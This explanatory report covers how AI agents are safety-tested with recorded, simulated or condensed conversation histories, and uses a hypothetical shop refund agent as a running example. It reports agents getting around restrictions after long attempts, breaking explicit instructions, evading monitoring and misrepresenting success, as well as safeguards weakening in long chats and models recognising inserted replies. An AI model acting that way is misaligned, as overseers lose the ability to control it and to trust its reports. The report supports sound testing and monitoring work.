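In a realism check, another model compared a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to choose the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them; random guessing would give 50%. That model and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so both could miss the same flaws. A more directly useful result is that simulated GPT-5.4 runs had about the same rates of misbehaviour as real ones.

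In these tests, "the next response" can include hundreds of tool calls, so the method covers many on-policy steps after a prefix from the old model and is much closer to a trajectory-level test than regenerating one chat message. OpenAI has continued to use the approach. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

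### Public conversations and rare failures

Researchers outside a company can't normally see its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good, given that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies.

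But about 67% of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so it contains little evidence about long conversations. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents. WildChat would be a poor substitute for the shop's own records.

Recordings are unlikely to contain very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for this.

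Suppose 1% of a shop's conversations include an incomplete order lookup, and the agent makes a forbidden payment in 5% of those and in no others. The overall failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 30 with an incomplete lookup and would have a 22% chance of containing no failures. The shop could fairly easily run 1,500 conversations with an incomplete lookup instead, and it should then see about 75 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that group by 1% gives the group's contribution to the overall rate. The shop still has to sample the other 99% of conversations, and the method only works if it already suspects that incomplete lookups are dangerous.

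### Models that recognise foreign replies

When a test uses a recorded or edited history, the model may also be able to tell that it didn't write the replies under its name, and then behave differently. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this ability *prefill awareness*. They distinguish *detection*, where the model correctly says that the text is not its own, from *resistance*, where it abandons the direction the text has taken.

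To avoid subjects where safety training might influence the answer, they wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, as the model's reasoning, as the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply.

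When asked afterwards whether any of the text was not its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never misidentified its own text as inserted. With stronger prompting, it detected as many as 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Detection and resistance often occurred separately. For example, after a fabricated earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases. Differences in style mainly affected detection, while the direction of the argument mainly affected resistance.

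Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also tested recorded runs in which an assistant had begun to do something seriously harmful. Safety testers use such runs to see whether a new model will continue the harmful actions. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 responded that the earlier actions were not its own. The researchers had no control for this figure because they had no examples of the model itself behaving so badly. The model might respond this way to any harmful text, including text it wrote.

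Other results suggest that models often rely on superficial clues. Some were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful runs as well as other models' runs. In one set of recordings, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. The wording of the question also had a large effect.

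The cleanest comparison used ordinary conversations in which the researchers had replaced some of the assistant's replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling replaced replies from original ones. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced reply as more suspicious about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the models almost never remarked on the replaced replies when they were simply asked to continue the conversation, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so at all.

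### Why foreign replies mattered in one study and not the other

Deployment Simulation found that the old model's prefixes caused only modest errors, while the work on prefill awareness found that some models can recognise text they didn't write and resist it. These findings are compatible, partly because Deployment Simulation compared average rates of misbehaviour, whereas the prefill work mostly asked models directly whether they wrote something. A model that could answer correctly might never consider the question in normal use.

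The foreign text also differed greatly between these tests. In Deployment Simulation, it was ordinary replies by a closely related model. In the preference experiments, it argued for something the model didn't prefer, and in the harmful runs it described actions the model would probably have refused. A history is more likely to cause a problem the further it is from what the model would have written, and testers who want to study rare and dangerous situations tend to need histories that are far from the model's own writing.

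Williams and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones, while it recognised nearly all traditional tests. This result doesn't show whether models notice foreign replies, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, which contained none.

Averages can hide large effects in individual conversations. In the replays by Li and colleagues, replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score only slightly. But of 157 selected conversations that had failed a pass-or-fail task, 48% passed in at least one replay that changed a single reply, though chance probably explains some of these reversals. In a separate set of 264 conversations, neutral text matching the length of the original replies had almost the same effect as "Acknowledged", so the change in length doesn't explain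 the gain.

Testers can accept some off-policy error when they use an old model's recorded conversations to estimate a new model's average failure rate, especially if the two models are similar. They have much less reason to trust those conversations when they want to know what the new model will do in one dangerous situation.

### Choosing histories for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to move its agent to a newer model. It could start by taking 60,000 decision points from its records, having the new model choose the next action at each one, and checking for forbidden payments. This is inexpensive and uses real customers' messages. To check how realistic the set-up is, the shop should also replay some of the old agent's decisions with the old model. If the old model makes forbidden payments more or less often in the replay than it did in real use, the shop has to fix its test environment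 before relying on the new model's results.

Next, the shop needs whole trajectories in which the new agent writes its own side of the conversation. Before release, the shop can generate these with a simulated customer, though some of the conversations will be unrealistic. After releasing the agent to a small share of customers, the shop can sample its real histories and repeat the replay on them. The difference between the results on old and new histories shows how much the old histories distorted the first test.

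For rare situations, the shop can often avoid writing the agent's replies itself. It controls the customer's messages and the tool results in a test, so it can make an order lookup return an incomplete result and wait for the agent to misread it. If the agent does so in 2% of 5,000 runs, the shop gets 100 on-policy prefixes. It could continue each one 30 times, but continuations of the same prefix are likely to turn out alike, so the 3,000 continuations would not count as independent runs. If none contained a forbidden payment, a cautious analysis would use a sample size of 100, the number of prefixes. The shop could then conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of such misreadings lead to a history from which the agent typically goes on to make a forbidden payment.

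## What deployed systems have shown

The shop needs to know how long its real trajectories get before it can decide how many long ones to sample. Published records of chatbots and coding agents suggest that most sessions are short and a few are extremely long. OpenAI has also described failures in long sessions that its tests had missed, though usually without the figures needed to calculate failure rates.

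### How long real sessions are

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 2.5 turns across its full collection of about a million conversations. About 41% of the conversations had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten. The conversations in that 3.7% had at least 11 turns each, so they contain at least 16% of all turns.

*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analysed about 88,000 conversations that people had shared, a few of which had more than 700 messages. The study left 8,412 conversations of unusual length out of its charts. That is reasonable in a portrait of typical users, but a safety tester would want to examine those conversations.

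For agents, the number of turns is a poor guide to the number of steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to about ten actions on average, for a total of roughly 40 actions, twice the refund agent's limit. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 public sessions and separated agents built into a code editor from those that developers run from a command line.

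| Setting | Typical session | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations in WildChat | 2.5 turns (average) | 3.7% have more than 10 turns |
| Claude Code | 4 turns, about 10 actions in each | some messages set off over 100 actions |
| Agents in a code editor | 3 turns (median) | about 5% reach 25 turns |
| Command-line agents | 5 turns (median) | about 5% reach 59 turns |

Sessions with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, look similar. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a median of 3 turns and 15 model calls per session. Means can be much higher than medians because a few long sessions raise them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, an average of about 13 messages and 110 tool calls per session.

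The longest runs can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that it came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. If so, an agent's runs can grow longer than those its developer tested even when the model stays the same.

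Most of the conversation tests in earlier sections are about as long as a typical session, but shorter than the long ones. The attacks in *MultiBreak* have two to six turns, and those in C3LLM have five. Conversations in MT-bench, a widely used test of chatbot quality, have two. Newer coding tests are longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user sends about seven messages per trial, and one of the longest runs had 27 messages and more than 1,000 agent steps. But about one in 20 of the command-line sessions in Tang and colleagues' data had at least twice as many turns as that run.

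### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but after many messages it gives a response that violates its safeguards. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the post followed a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT assisted him, in conversations that went back months.

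The statement is credible because it fits the experiments on long contexts and a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. But it omits how long the conversations were, how many went wrong and how many equally long ones went well. It also can't show whether the length of the conversations or their content caused the problem, since a person in distress who writes for hours fills the history with distressed messages.

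Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations. The company also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI had picked test conversations on which models were likely to fail, so multiplying the two figures would not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

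In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described two further changes. The company trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs when answering later messages. It also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that record such signs for use in later conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

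In tests of long single conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could describe any of these changes:

| Meaning of "50%" | Safe responses before and after | Unsafe responses before and after |
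|---|---|---|
| Half as many safe responses again | 40% → 60% | 60% → 40% |
| Half as many safe responses again | 64% → 96% | 36% → 4% |
| 50 percentage points more | 45% → 95% | 55% → 5% |
| Half as many unsafe responses | 90% → 95% | 10% → 5% |

OpenAI says the tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response, so the improvement most naturally means 50% more safe responses. If so, the earlier system responded safely in at most two-thirds of the test cases, because the improved rate can't exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% from October 2025. The most likely explanation is that the new test cases were harder, which would mean the two results can't be compared.

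The post also gives no conversation lengths, numbers of test cases or margins of error for these tests. To know whether the safeguards still weaken as conversations get longer, a tester would need the rate of safe responses at several lengths, before and after the change. OpenAI did check for a side effect in everyday chats, where users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

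### A model that worked for much longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a more detailed account of tests that missed failures in long runs. The company had built a model to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed.

OpenAI found that its model sometimes got around restrictions where earlier models had given up, in one case after about an hour of trying. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded that run as safe. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. After being trained to remember them, the model followed its instructions for longer.

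OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It says that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures. This may be the most valuable claim in the account for testers, because it suggests that improvements on the tests carried over to deployment.

It also changed its monitoring of the model. Its earlier controls mostly approved or blocked single actions, which can miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look acceptable. The new monitor follows the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user.

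To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action again in a replay. It also already knew about the situations it replayed, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

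OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The account doesn't include the number of runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of serious evasion would be 1% if there were 300 independent runs and 0.01% if there were 30,000, provided the monitor detects every serious case.

### Failure rates from real coding sessions

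Public recordings of coding agents come with a known number of sessions. Tang and colleagues used a language model to search such recordings for episodes in which a developer's messages showed that the agent had gone wrong, and kept 16,118 after a second check. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction or limit. In about 90%, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, or one for every 1,900 sessions.

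The recordings give only weak evidence about the effect of session length. Tang and colleagues found 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions and 13 per 100 in the shorter editor sessions, but the two groups used different agents for different tasks, and developers who hand over more work may notice fewer mistakes. The researchers attributed only 4% of the episodes to a loss of earlier context, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions. But most of these sessions were short, and the language model that assigned causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time.

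The rates also depend heavily on what a study counts. Baumann and colleagues report that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. That is roughly nine times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues report in command-line sessions, even though the two studies share some recordings. Baumann and colleagues count every message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Tang and colleagues combine related messages into one episode, and their second check removed almost half of the episodes they had first extracted.

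Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. If each affected session contains one such action and has 110 tool calls, the average for *SWE-chat*, a rate of 2% per session is about one action in 5,500. A step-level test of 1,000 randomly chosen actions would therefore probably contain none.

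All these recordings come from developers who agreed to publish them, so they leave out most company work. *SWE-chat* may also miss some of the worst sessions, because its logs are saved only when a developer keeps some of the agent's work. About 16% of its sessions come from the logging tool maker's own software project.

Companies that supply models have more data but can't always see whole trajectories. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' agents send through its API, so it had Claude assess nearly a million tool calls one at a time. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If each run had 40 calls, anywhere from 0.8% to 32% of runs could have contained an irreversible action. The shop, by contrast, can record each of its agent's trajectories from start to finish.

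### Shortening the history instead of testing it

An operator can also prevent long trajectories. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, some users reported strange replies in long conversations. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". It limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and required them to clear the context after each session. Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* that the limits were six and 60 by 22 February.

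The cap affected few people, since Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. It also took effect immediately, while a new test or round of training would have taken time. Five turns still allow too many conversations to test them all, as the shop's numbers show, but a tester can run many tests at the maximum length.

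Clearing the context can remove information the model needs to recognize a risk, as OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations shows. If a user shows signs of wanting to hurt someone in one conversation and asks a related question in the next, the second conversation may look harmless by itself. OpenAI's safety summaries therefore bring back some of the earlier context, whereas Microsoft removed old context because it confused the model. OpenAI also has ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions, but leaves the decision to the user.

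A coding agent needs its earlier history to do much useful work, so its software usually condenses that history and carries on. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and found that both condensed histories and switches between models within a session occur in ordinary use. After a switch, the new model continues from an off-policy history, so a company that lets users change models should test its agent on such histories.

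Condensing also creates a new kind of history. Suppose a customer of the refund agent fails the identity check and then talks for a long time about a damaged lamp. The software replaces all this with a summary: the customer wants a refund for a lamp, the order exists and the rules allow a refund. Every statement in the summary is true, but it omits the failed check, so the agent may pay. If each summary has a 2% chance of dropping that fact, a run that the software condenses ten times has about an 18% chance of losing it.

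Average scores for summaries can hide errors like this. OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries have a small flaw. It could also mean that five in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong, which would be much more dangerous.

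Companies already test some changes of this kind. GitHub developed several changes that make Copilot cheaper to run, including one that trims repetitive tool output from the history. It tested them on coding benchmarks and then in controlled experiments with users before releasing them, according to GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*. The shop could test for safety in a similar way by having its real software condense long on-policy histories, then letting the agent continue from both the full and the condensed version of each. If forbidden payments are more common after the condensed versions, the summaries are leaving out something the agent needs. Some of the histories should be long enough for the software to condense several times, because each new summary builds on the previous one and can't recover a fact that it lost.
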